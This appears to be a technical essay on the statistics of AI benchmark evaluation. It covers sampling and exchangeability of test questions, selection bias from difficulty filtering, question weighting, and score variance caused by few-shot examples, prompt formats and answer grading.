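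R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* only partly accepts this, because restricting the pool of words also restricts the words to which the result applies. Counterbalancing cancels out differences in how hard the words are, but the hint may still help with some words more than others. Similarly, one model can outscore another on a shared set of questions because many of them are about organic chemistry, and lose that lead on a set with fewer such questions.

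### Loevinger's objection

Jane Loevinger, a psychologist, rejected the idea that test questions are a sample. In a passage from 1965 that Shavelson and Webb reproduce, she objected that theories of random sampling misdescribe how tests are made, which is almost always by "expert selection rather than random sampling". The objection she considered deeper was that the word "population" implies that one could in principle "catalog, or display, or index all possible members", and a selection that is not tied to such a system cannot be random. She even argued that test theorists must treat every set of questions as fixed.

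Loevinger accepts that neither the population nor its catalogue can be completed. She requires only a system in which every possible member has a place, so that a lottery could select it. A dictionary comes close to being such a system for words, so Clark's position is easier to defend than that of someone who writes test questions.

Some arithmetic benchmarks fully meet the requirement. Suppose a template for a school problem has a child buy *a* boxes of *b* pencils and give away *c* of them. If a program chooses among 20 names, takes *a* and *b* from 3 to 12, and takes *c* from 1 to 9, the template yields 20 × 10 × 10 × 9 = 18,000 problems. A hundred templates of that size yield 1.8 million. The program can number all the problems and pick from them at random, even though nobody has written most of them out.

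The population of "graduate-level science questions" is hard to define because no rule determines which questions belong to it, and two professors might disagree about a given one. The number of possible questions isn't the problem, since a computer could number every string of up to 2,000 characters, and the list would include every question within that length.

McDonald defends the idea of a domain of questions, but he warns that test makers may not know what qualifies a question for membership, or may be unable to write another one that does. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies, for example, can have only nine questions, though he suggests that Haydn's 104 symphonies might be enough to treat the domain as infinite. He also argues that, even with a clear definition, writing questions differs from sampling people at random, because the best questions probably come first. Later ones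 are likely to be worse, to belong less clearly to the domain and to fall into clumps. He concludes that test makers have to justify the assumption of a domain separately for each test.

Even a complete catalogue of possible questions doesn't determine how often each should come up. Suppose a program asks about whole numbers from 1 to 9,999. If it picks each number with equal probability, 90% of the numbers it picks will have four digits. If it first picks a length from one to four digits, with each length equally likely, and then a number of that length, 25% will. A model that is right 79% of the time on four-digit numbers and 99% of the time on shorter ones would have a generalized accuracy of 81% under the first scheme and 94% under the second. Both schemes cover the same questions, and arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

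### A bridge with two spans

*Two spans of the bridge of inference* (Jessica, 2024) quotes a 1956 passage in which the statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey suggested that statistics should carry only part of the inference. Their example is a geneticist who experiments on fruit flies of one race of one species. Statistics can support conclusions only about that race, but the geneticist will usually, and often wisely, extend them to the whole species, to all fruit flies or to a larger group of insects. Cornfield and Tukey compare this to crossing a river on two bridge spans that meet at an island. The statistical span reaches only the island. The rest of the crossing is the "subject-matter span", which usually only better knowledge of the field can strengthen.

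A set of a hundred arithmetic templates that generates 1.8 million problems defines a clear population of questions. A random sample of those problems supports a statistical conclusion about all of them. Extending that conclusion to school arithmetic requires a judgement about whether the templates cover what schools teach, including fractions, diagrams and badly worded problems. Sampling more problems from the same templates does not inform that judgement.

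Researchers can also choose how broad a population their statistical inference covers. Ten variants of each of ten templates give a fairly precise estimate for those ten templates. The same 100 results give a much less precise estimate if the tester treats the templates as a sample from a larger collection, as Qiu's experiments with GSM-Symbolic showed. Cornfield and Tukey thought it was often worth accepting a less certain statistical inference to reach a population closer to the one of interest, particularly when the subject-matter argument connecting the two is weak. By that reasoning, a tester who can run only 100 problems and wants to know about school arithmetic should use 100 templates once each, provided that the collection of templates is broad.

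For graduate-level science, it is hard to say what the island is. The best candidate for GPQA-Diamond is the wider set of questions that its writers and checkers might have produced. Nobody drew the benchmark's questions at random from that set, so even the first, statistical span rests on a judgement. A commenter on Jessica's post doubted that this span is ever purely statistical, which seems right here. The metaphor is still useful because it separates doubts about whether the same procedure would produce similar questions from doubts about whether those questions represent graduate science.

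Another commenter proposed explicitly modeling what a result depends on instead of judging whether it generalizes. In this method, called poststratification, an analyst estimates the result separately for each kind of case, then weights the estimates to match the mix in the population of interest. In the example with four-digit numbers, anyone who knows the accuracy for each length can calculate the average for any mix of lengths. The same could be done for biology, physics and chemistry questions if someone specified the mix. The questions within each subject would also have to be typical of that subject, and whether they are is the original problem on a smaller scale.

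### Exchangeability

Shavelson and Webb answer Loevinger with an idea from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who replaced random selection with a judgement of symmetry. Questions are exchangeable, for a person making a prediction, if their order carries no information about the results. Writing *X*ᵢ for the result on question *i*, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this means that for every reordering *π* of the *n* questions

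$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=P(X_{\pi(1)}=x_1,\dots,X_{\pi(n)}=x_n).$$

The sequence right, right, wrong is then as probable as wrong, right, right. The results need not be independent, since several right answers may lead the person to expect another.

De Finetti proved that anyone who judges a sequence exchangeable, however far it continues, must give a particular sequence with *s* right answers among *n* the probability

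$$\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,dF(\theta)$$

for some distribution *F*. In other words, the person reasons as if the model had an unknown success rate *θ* and every answer were an independent draw at that rate. The population rate comes out of the judgement, and nobody has to catalogue the questions. If *F* is uniform, the probability of success on the next question is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). GPT 5 Mini's 159 right answers to 198 GPQA-Diamond questions give 160/200, or exactly 80%.

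The weak point is the assumption that the next question belongs to the same sequence. A tester can make the 198 questions exchangeable with one another by shuffling them, but this doesn't show that a 199th question from somewhere else is exchangeable with them. A science question that has not passed GPQA's filter clearly does not belong. There is a better case for including a new question from the same writers and checkers, but if McDonald is right that writers use up their best ideas first, it will differ systematically from the earlier ones.

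Whether questions are exchangeable also depends on what a person knows. Someone who has learned that chemistry is unusually hard for models can no longer treat a chemistry question and a biology question as exchangeable, but may still treat chemistry questions as exchangeable with each other. Problems generated from templates are exchangeable if a program draws each one at random from all 1.8 million. If the program instead produces ten variants of each of ten templates, a model's results on variants of the same template tend to agree, so only whole templates can be exchangeable.

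Shavelson and Webb say that, at best, exchangeability suggests that "random facets abound", meaning that test makers can often treat questions as random even though nobody drew them at random. This permissiveness is also the main reason for caution. A random draw leaves a record that a sceptic can inspect, but two people can agree on every fact about how a benchmark was made and still disagree about whether the next question is like the others. Existing results cannot settle that disagreement because they cover only questions that have already been written.

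### Keeping to a list

Survey statisticians can avoid hypothetical populations altogether by making claims only about a real list. Suppose the list has *N* questions and *y*ⱼ is the model's score on question *j*. The quantity of interest is the average over the list,

$$\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}y_j .$$

The tester draws a probability sample, in which every question on the list has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If all samples of *n* questions are equally likely and *s*² is the variance of the sampled scores, the standard error is

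$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{s^2}{n}}\,.$$

This method, called finite-population inference, requires no theory about how the questions came to exist, because all the randomness comes from the lottery. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) apply it to AI systems in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, treating the complete evaluation set as the population. Freiesleben and Zezulka also accept a random sample from an underlying population in place of the usual condition of independent draws from one distribution.

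The method suits arithmetic templates very well. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 randomly chosen problems right, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, and the estimate applies to all 1.8 million problems. The method also meets Loevinger's criteria, since the list is explicit and the selection is random.

For GPQA-Diamond, the method gives only the accuracy on the benchmark itself, with no sampling error, because a tester who runs all 198 questions has *n* = *N*. The tester cannot treat the 198 as a random sample of the full set of 448, because questions that failed the makers' filter had no chance of selection. To learn about a wider range of science, someone would need a wider list, such as every question set in the final examinations of 50 physics departments in one year. A random sample from that list would support firm claims about those examinations. Someone would still have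 to judge how relevant the examinations are to graduate-level science, though that judgement might be easier than for the 198 filtered questions.

### Claims that need no population

Even if Loevinger is right about graduate-level science and nobody can specify the population of possible questions, GPT 5 Mini still answered 159 of the 198 benchmark questions correctly. An estimate of its accuracy on the benchmark, with the matching error bar, is also unaffected.

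Comparisons between models on the list also remain valid without a population of questions, and they can include a significance test. Suppose two models each make one independent attempt at every question. If they had identical chances of success on each question, their two results on any question would be equally likely to occur the other way round. A tester can therefore swap the results on a random selection of questions, recalculate the difference between the scores, and repeat this thousands of times, counting how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. Because the calculation treats the questions as fixed, a small count is evidence that the models differ on this list but does not show how they would compare on another.

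A model's answer to a single question can settle some claims. One correct and original proof of an open problem shows that the model could prove it, regardless of how the tester chose the problem. One wrong sum refutes the claim that a model never makes mistakes in arithmetic. Neither result shows how often the model would succeed or fail on other questions.

A tester can also make the conditional claim that, if future questions are exchangeable with the 198 and the uniform prior is reasonable, the model has an 80% chance of answering the next one correctly. Readers then have to decide whether those conditions hold for the questions they have in mind. The tester cannot defend the unconditional claim that the model answers 80% of graduate-level science questions correctly, give or take six points, because both figures would refer to a population that nobody has described.

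Benchmark makers can define the population of possible questions more precisely by describing how they produced their questions in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. "Questions that pass this procedure" is a more definite category than "graduate-level science questions", even though no list of its members exists. How definite it is depends on who wrote the questions, what instructions they followed and which questions the makers discarded.

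## How benchmark questions are chosen

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 7.0% relied on random selection alone to choose their questions. The makers of the others used their own judgement, a fixed rule or whatever questions were available, sometimes combined with random selection.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

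The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, discarded papers that did not seem to introduce a new benchmark or that required audio or video, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept 445. For each benchmark, one expert filled in a long form with an entry on how the makers had selected their questions from all the possible ones. The review misses benchmarks, some of them influential, that companies released without peer review.

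The form offered four methods of selection, and the expert could tick more than one. Convenience sampling means using questions because they are easy to obtain. C-Eval, for example, tests knowledge in Chinese with questions from existing school, university and professional exams. In targeted sampling, the makers define a range of tasks and deliberately choose questions within it, such as questions about news stories on which sources disagree. In criterion sampling, they apply a rule to a larger collection, for instance by filtering recent machine learning papers and turning them into questions about the literature. In random sampling, they define a range of tasks and select from it at random.

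| Method | Share of benchmarks using it at all | Share using it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | 39.3% (or 27.0%) | 12.3% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The table gives two totals for convenience sampling because Bean and colleagues report two different figures. In their results, they report that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which makes 39.3%, but in their recommendations they give 27.0% as if it were the total.

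The other figures fit a total of 39.3% for convenience sampling better than 27.0%. Benchmarks with a single method add up to 47.6%, so the remaining 52.4% should have combined at least two. With a total of 27.0%, the first column would add up to 145.5%. Subtracting the single-method benchmarks would leave 97.9% to spread over the 52.4%, an average of only 1.87 methods each. With 39.3%, the average is 2.10. The lower total could be right only if the experts left this entry blank for at least about 3.5% of benchmarks.

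All these shares are rough. Two experts independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their answers about sampling overlapped by only 37.8% on average, the second-lowest agreement of the 30 entries compared. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.12. Bean and colleagues take such low agreement as a sign that their definitions need work. Unclear papers may also contribute, since Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that benchmark makers often don't clearly explain how they chose their content.

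Convenience sampling leaves the choice of questions to whoever made the source, who may have had a different purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition whose setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper because competitors can't use calculators. A benchmark built from AIME problems therefore reveals little about how well a model calculates with awkward numbers, and adding problems from another ten years of competitions would not change that. Benchmark makers also inherit earlier choices when they reuse material, and 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from older ones.

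Bean and colleagues recommend making more use of random sampling or stratified sampling, which divides the questions into groups, such as subjects, and draws at random within each. They also say that a small, well-designed set can support better conclusions than a large one. As in finite-population inference, a random sample represents only the collection it is drawn from, so benchmark makers also have to choose that collection well.

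### Filtering for difficulty

Makers of difficult benchmarks often discard questions that prove too easy, because running them costs money and reveals little about how the best models compare. They can use either models or people to identify these questions.

Two of the benchmarks studied in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) were filtered using models. One is HellaSwag, which describes an event and asks which of four endings is the most likely continuation. Its makers used a language model to write wrong endings and other models to distinguish them from the real one. They replaced the endings that were easy to spot and repeated the process, so the final wrong answers are ones that models often misclassified as real. This makes the questions harder without changing which events they describe.

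ANLI filtered whole questions. Each question gives a short passage and a statement, and the model must decide whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote statements to fool a particular model and noted why they thought it had gone wrong. The test set contains the statements that fooled the model and that other people judged correctly labelled. Later rounds used stronger models.

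Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions released in 2025, filtered questions when they were submitted. Experts around the world proposed questions, a program tested them on several leading models, and human reviewers considered only those that all or nearly all of the models got wrong.

GPQA-Diamond keeps only the GPQA questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, which removed 250 of the 448 questions. Requiring both experts to be right helps remove faulty questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that expert accuracy on all of GPQA rises from 65% to 74% after discounting questions that the experts later identified as flawed. But the expert requirement also removes sound questions that are hard even for experts, while the non-expert requirement removes easier ones, so the net effect on a model's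 score is difficult to predict.

The filter also makes the checkers' results useless as a human comparison, because they score 100% on GPQA-Diamond by construction. Even new experts would score higher on the selected questions than on the whole pool. Suppose an expert's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the pool. New experts would average 50% on the whole pool, but 75% on the questions that two earlier experts had both answered correctly.

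Makers of educational tests also try out their questions and discard some. According to Jiang and colleagues, professional standards call for a trial on a representative sample of test takers, followed by checks that each question works as intended and that the set covers a suitable range of difficulty. ANLI and Humanity's Last Exam instead tried out their questions on a few particular models and kept the ones those models got wrong. This matters when the rankings later include those models or close relatives of them.

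### How a filter separates equal models

Suppose two models would each score 50% on a large pool of questions. Each model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the pool, and its chance on a given question is unrelated to the other model's. The benchmark makers let the first model try each question once and keep only the questions it fails.

If the first model has a chance *x* of answering a question correctly, the question survives with probability 1 − *x*. The survivors are therefore mostly questions on which the model is weak, but they include some on which it was merely unlucky. If the same model takes the test again, its expected score is

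$$\frac{\int_0^1 x(1-x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 (1-x)\,dx}=\frac{1/6}{1/2}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

The second model's strengths are unrelated to which questions survived, so it still scores 50%. The filter has created a 17-point gap between equally good models. With 198 questions and one attempt at each, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points, so the usual error bars would not reveal the problem and a tester would report a clear win for the second model.

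The size of the gap depends on how consistent the first model is. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, it scores zero on the retest. If its answers vary, a stricter filter lowers its score. Requiring *k* failures in a row reduces the expected score to 1/(*k* + 2), or 25% for two failures and 14% for five.

Real models tend to find the same questions hard, which narrows the gap. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' chances of success across the pool, the second model's expected score on the surviving questions is

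$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{r}{6}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the second model scores 42%. With a perfect correlation, it scores 33%, the same as the first model. The ranking is then fair again, but both scores are 17 points below the models' accuracy on the original pool.

A filter can also create the appearance of progress. Suppose the first model's developer releases a new version that is no better overall but has different weaknesses. It could score up to 50% on the filtered questions, and the developer could announce a gain of 17 points. The selection therefore explains part of the low scores at a filtered benchmark's launch and part of the rise that follows. Filtering is less of a problem if the benchmark's makers use models that nobody will later compare, although new models may share weaknesses with the old ones.

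### Meng's identity

The effect of a filter is a special case of an identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018. Take a finite population of *N* questions, from which a benchmark includes *n*, so that the sampled fraction is *f* = *n*/*N*. Let *y*ⱼ be a model's score on question *j*, and let *R*ⱼ be 1 if the benchmark includes that question and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\bar{y}_{\text{sample}}-\bar{y}_{\text{population}}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma ,$$

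where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores in the population and *ρ* is the correlation between a question's score and its inclusion.

The population average of *R*ⱼ is *f*, and the average of *R*ⱼ*y*ⱼ is *f* times the sample mean, so the covariance of *R* and *y* is *f* times the error on the left-hand side. By definition, the covariance also equals *ρσ* times the standard deviation of *R*, which is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by *f* proves the identity. The identity holds exactly for every sample, however the makers chose it.

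In the example of the two models, the filter keeps half the pool, so the square root equals 1. The correlation between failing a question and the chance of success on it is −0.577, and the standard deviation of the chances is 0.289. Multiplying the three numbers gives −0.167, which is the 17 points that the first model lost.

The square root grows quickly when a benchmark covers only a small part of its population. Suppose again that a model would answer 80% of 100,000 science questions correctly, and a benchmark contains 198 of them. The square root is then about 22, and the scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.4. A lottery would typically produce a correlation of about 0.003, positive or negative, which gives the usual standard error of 2.8 points. If the makers' preferences produce a correlation of −0.005, the benchmark score will be 4.5 points too low. Nobody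 could notice such a weak preference by reading the questions, and measuring it would require the model's scores on all the questions left out.

### More data from a biased sample

Kawano and colleagues tested what happens when a biased sample grows. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked with language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. All 68,371 responses have a rating, so the researchers could compare their estimates with the true averages. The experiment measured users' satisfaction rather than whether answers were correct, but the sampling problem is the same.

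PRISM's participants often saw several responses and chose one to continue the conversation. The chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, and the rejected ones 54.1. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which a rejected response was about twice as likely to appear as a chosen one, then analysed each as if it were a simple random sample. A company's sample would be skewed in a similar way if it reviewed its chatbot's work mainly by reading conversations users complained about. They estimated average satisfaction separately for 63 combinations of model and conversation type and repeated the procedure 100 times.

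At a sample size of 5%, the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion was only 0.029 in magnitude. In Meng's identity, this gives an error of

$$0.029\times\sqrt{\frac{0.95}{0.05}}\;\sigma\approx 0.13\,\sigma .$$

If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimate would be about 3 points too low. Kawano and colleagues describe the bias as typical of online survey panels that people join by choice.

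A 5% sample of PRISM contains about 3,400 responses, but its bias produces an error of 0.13 standard deviations in the estimated overall average. A simple random sample of *m* responses has a standard error of roughly *σ*/√*m*, so about 63 random responses, less than 2% as many, would give an error of the same size.

Larger samples did not remove the bias. They narrowed the 95% confidence intervals around the wrong value, so the intervals contained the true averages far less than 95% of the time. Kawano and colleagues cite Meng's point that more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate when the data are biased. If the bias equals one standard error, a 95% interval contains the truth about 83% of the time. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error and reduces this to 48%, and quadrupling it again reduces it to 2%.

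Kawano and colleagues also considered whether an AI judge could fix the estimates. In prediction-powered inference, a model predicts the rating of every response, and the analyst uses the human ratings in the sample to correct the predictions' average error. A biased sample makes this correction biased too, unless the predictions account for whatever caused the bias. In PRISM, the judge's predictions for chosen and rejected responses differed by about 5 points, while the real ratings differed by about 28, so the judge missed most of the difference. The researchers also note that one cannot tell from the sampled ratings alone whether a proposed correction for the selection is right.

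Survey statisticians can correct for uneven selection if they planned it. If *π*ⱼ is the chance that a probability sample includes question *j*, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each score by the inverse of that chance:

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in\text{sample}}\frac{y_j}{\pi_j}.$$

Benchmark makers could use this to filter for difficulty without losing the original population. Suppose the first model in the earlier example attempts 1,000 questions and fails 500. The makers keep all 500 failures and draw 50 of the 500 successes by lottery. On a retest, the model's expected score is 1/3 on the failures and 2/3 on the successes. Each failure counts once and each success ten times, so the estimate is

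$$\frac{500\times\frac{1}{3}+10\times 50\times\frac{2}{3}}{1000}=\frac{1}{2},$$

which is the model's accuracy on the whole pool. The benchmark still consists mostly of questions that the first model failed. If the makers had discarded every success, those questions would have had no chance of selection, and no weights could recover the original score.

### Equal weights as a choice

Even without a filter, someone has to decide how much each question counts. Most benchmark scores give every question the same weight, which looks neutral, but each subject then counts in proportion to the number of questions the makers included. If *w*_g is the share of questions in category *g* and *a*_g is the model's accuracy there, the score is

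$$\sum_g w_g\,a_g .$$

Ailem and colleagues at Microsoft illustrate this with a benchmark of 12 questions, seven about mathematics and the rest about writing code or text. Suppose one model gets 90% in mathematics and 50% in the other two categories, while another gets 70% in all three. If each question has equal weight, the first model scores 73% and the second 70%. If each category has equal weight, the first model's score falls to 63%, while the second's stays at 70%. Both calculations are valid, but they correspond to different target distributions, meaning the mix of questions a user cares about. A software company might give code almost all the weight.

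Ailem and colleagues studied four benchmarks: ANLI, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CNN/Daily Mail (summarizing news stories). For each benchmark, 8 to 14 models attempted about 1,000 to 1,200 questions. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now outdated, so the rankings are only of historical interest.

The team first tested whether models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. They made a table of results with a row for each question and a column for each model, then shuffled each column separately. Shuffling kept each model's total score but removed any connection between different models' results on the same question. In this method, called a permutation test, a pattern is significant if shuffled tables rarely reproduce it. On the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, the overall distribution of similarities between rows differed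 clearly from that in the shuffled tables, although some summary measures showed no difference. On CNN/Daily Mail, the rows were significantly more alike than in the shuffled tables.

Ailem and colleagues treat these connections as evidence against the usual assumption that questions are drawn independently and at random. But even a perfect random sample would fail the test if its population contained both easy and hard questions, because shuffling also removes the differences in difficulty between questions.

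Questions with similar wording tended to have similar results only on CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, similar results were more closely linked to the question writers' explanations of why a model had failed. For example, one question was about a tennis match and another about an ice hockey team's season, but in both cases the writer suspected that the model had got the arithmetic wrong. A benchmark balanced by topic could therefore still have too many questions that test the same weakness.

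The team then changed the weights in two ways. In one, they grouped questions on which the models had similar results, then either kept one representative question from each group or weighted questions by their distance from that representative. Some models moved by as many as five places in rankings of at most 14 models. In the other, they drew 100,000 sets of weights at random. Models' scores shifted by up to 10% on the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers and up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, the top two models swapped places in about half the draws.

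The random weights are less revealing than they seem. The team made every possible set of weights equally likely, and statisticians use the same procedure, under the name of the Bayesian bootstrap, to estimate ordinary sampling error. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the reweighted scores have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n+1}},$$

or 1.4 points for a score of 50% on 1,200 questions. Among 100,000 draws, the most extreme will usually be more than four standard deviations from the centre, so shifts of about 6 points in either direction are to be expected. The two leading models on ANLI were simply too close for 1,200 questions to separate. A user with a different target distribution would change the weights of whole categories together, and that could move scores much further. The weights based on groups come closer to this, but the groups reflect the models'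 own results and not any particular user's needs.

*BenchScope* (2026) later applied random weights to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions, using a ranking of more than 4,500 models by their average score on six benchmarks. When all sets of weights were equally likely, a different model took first place in 38% of trials, and 23 models ranked first at least once. With weights close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of trials. Two of the benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted nearly the same information twice. Dropping MMLU-Pro hardly changed the overall ranking but moved the leader down to fourth place.

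To find out whether a change in the mix of questions matters, researchers need to separate its effect from chance variation caused by using fewer or different questions. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) describes a method for doing this with models that have nearly equal scores. DIF stands for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is easier or harder for one group of test takers than for others of the same ability. Here the groups are families of models, such as Llama and Qwen. The method splits the models into two halves by publisher and uses one half to find questions with little DIF and set their weights. It then applies those weights to the other half, so no model's results affect the choice of questions used to rank it. The new weights preserve the original balance of categories and difficulty, and random subsets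 of the same size show how much the rankings would have changed by chance.

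## Few-shot examples, prompts and graders as further samples

The makers of a benchmark choose its questions, but whoever runs it makes further choices. For a few-shot prompt, the tester chooses the worked examples, their order and their format, down to the character that separates them. The tester also chooses how to mark the answers, which may mean picking a second language model as grader. The GPQA prompt that Vals AI reproduces has five worked examples. Five others would have been just as suitable, and the model might have scored differently with them.

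In generalizability theory, questions, examples and graders are all facets, or conditions of measurement. The analysis estimates how much variance each facet adds to the score.

### One set of examples for every question

Suppose a tester has *n*_q questions and *n*_e sets of examples, both drawn at random, and the model answers every question once with every set. The variance of its average score is

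$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_e}+\frac{\sigma_{qe}^2}{n_q n_e}.$$

The formula adapts one that Kishore (2026) gives in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* for language models that rate students' writing. The three numerators are called variance components. *σ*²_q measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and *σ*²_e measures how much changing the examples raises or lowers the whole score. *σ*²_qe measures how much the effect of the examples varies from question to question, together with the random variation in single answers.

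Most testers use one set of examples throughout, so *n*_e is 1 and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_{qe}^2}{n_q}+\sigma_e^2 .$$

The *σ*²_e term isn't divided by the number of questions. If the examples happen to suit the model, they raise its score on the whole benchmark, and adding more questions with the same examples doesn't remove that increase.

Take a model that scores about 80% on 1,000 questions. The variance of its right-or-wrong scores is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which gives the usual standard error of √(0.16/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If scores also vary between example sets with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is

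$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{1000}+0.02^2}\approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 points. Other designs give different results:

| Questions | Example sets | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One for all questions | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | One for all questions | 2.0 |
| No limit | One for all questions | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | Four, each used for 250 questions | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | A new random set for each question | 1.3 |

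Drawing new few-shot examples for each question removes nearly all the extra error, and the model still answers only 1,000 times. Keeping the same examples and asking ten times as many questions reduces the error by less than half a point.

A tester who has used only one set of examples cannot detect the problem from the results. The spread of scores across questions still gives a standard error of 1.3 points, but the resulting 95% interval would contain the true average only about 70% of the time. Qiu's intervals for tasks from a single code repository failed for the same reason. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) fixes its example lists once and reuses them word for word "to eliminate sampling variance". This makes the results repeatable, but those particular examples still affect every score.

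The extra term matters only to people who want to generalize to other prompts. A company that will always use the same five examples can treat them as fixed, just as benchmark accuracy is calculated on a fixed set of questions.

### How large the effects are

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem back to 2021, when Zhao and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt could shift performance by up to 30%. A year later Lu and colleagues showed that reordering the examples alone could change performance a lot, and that the best order for one model often did not suit another. Sclar and colleagues then varied only the formatting and, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found differences of up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B and a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 across 53 tasks. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language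 Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks in 2024 and found that rewording the instructions also changed the models' ranking.

These are mostly gaps between the best and worst prompt, which tend to widen as researchers try more prompts. The variance formula requires a standard deviation. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models ten sets of examples in ten orders each, with 500 test questions per task. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.25 points between sets and 1.97 points between orders of the same set. For GPT-5-nano, the only commercial model they tested, it was 1.98 points between sets and 2.34 between orders.

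The 2 points in the worked example are therefore realistic, although part of Li and colleagues' figure of 2.25 points would shrink on a longer test. If changing the examples flips enough individual answers to make *σ*²_qe 0.05, this adds 1 point of standard deviation on 500 questions. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 2.0 points that more questions would not reduce.

The variation also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-5-nano's scores varied by only about 1 point on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by 5 to 6 points on DBPedia, where the model sorts short texts into 14 categories. Larger models were generally steadier, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 varied by 9 points between example sets on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

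Some changes have much larger effects. Su and colleagues tried 30 characters as the separator between examples on MMLU. The gap between the best and worst character was 16 to 29 points for four open models and 46 points for GPT-4o, which scored 79% with "@" and 33% with a question mark. GPT-4o's standard deviation across all 30 characters was much smaller, at 8.8 points. Changing the character could put any of the compared models in first place. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and was lowest with the original order. This was a single experiment on one model, and its standard deviation of about 14 points is far above anything Li and colleagues found on MMLU for models of similar size.

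More examples do not reliably help. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that as the number of examples grows, the order of examples matters less on classification tasks but more on reasoning tasks.

### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

Many of the largest effects may come from how answers are graded. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Flaw or Artifact?* that earlier researchers usually searched replies for a fixed pattern or compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options. Both methods can mark a model wrong when it can answer correctly but doesn't put the answer where the program looks for it.

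One study tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts when its answer was taken to be the option it gave the highest probability. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when Gemma 2 wrote out its answers and another language model judged whether they matched the correct ones. For four open models, the average correlation between the rankings produced by different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The comparison changed both how the models answered and how they were graded, but it suggests that rewording a prompt has much less effect on what models know than earlier results implied.

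Individual answers still changed with the prompt. When people checked Gemma 2's replies to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, only 52% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 prompts. If such changes go in both directions, they are part of *σ*²_qe and largely cancel out over thousands of questions, but less so over the 198 in GPQA-Diamond.

Other experiments also suggest that scores depend on how answers are marked. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five prompt formats on seven tasks and found that differences in accuracy were closely tied to whether a program could read the answer. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave Qwen2.5-7B one worked example before each GSM8K problem. It scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's special answer marker, and 86.9% when the researchers asked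 it to restate its final answer as a number. Verma marked the same saved set of GSM8K replies with three plausible rules for finding the answer and got scores of 55%, 88% and 90%.

Whether an answer the grader can't parse should count as wrong depends on what the score is meant to show. For a business that feeds replies into other software, a missing answer marker is a real failure, but it is poor evidence that a model can't do arithmetic.

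### Few-shot prompting in 2026

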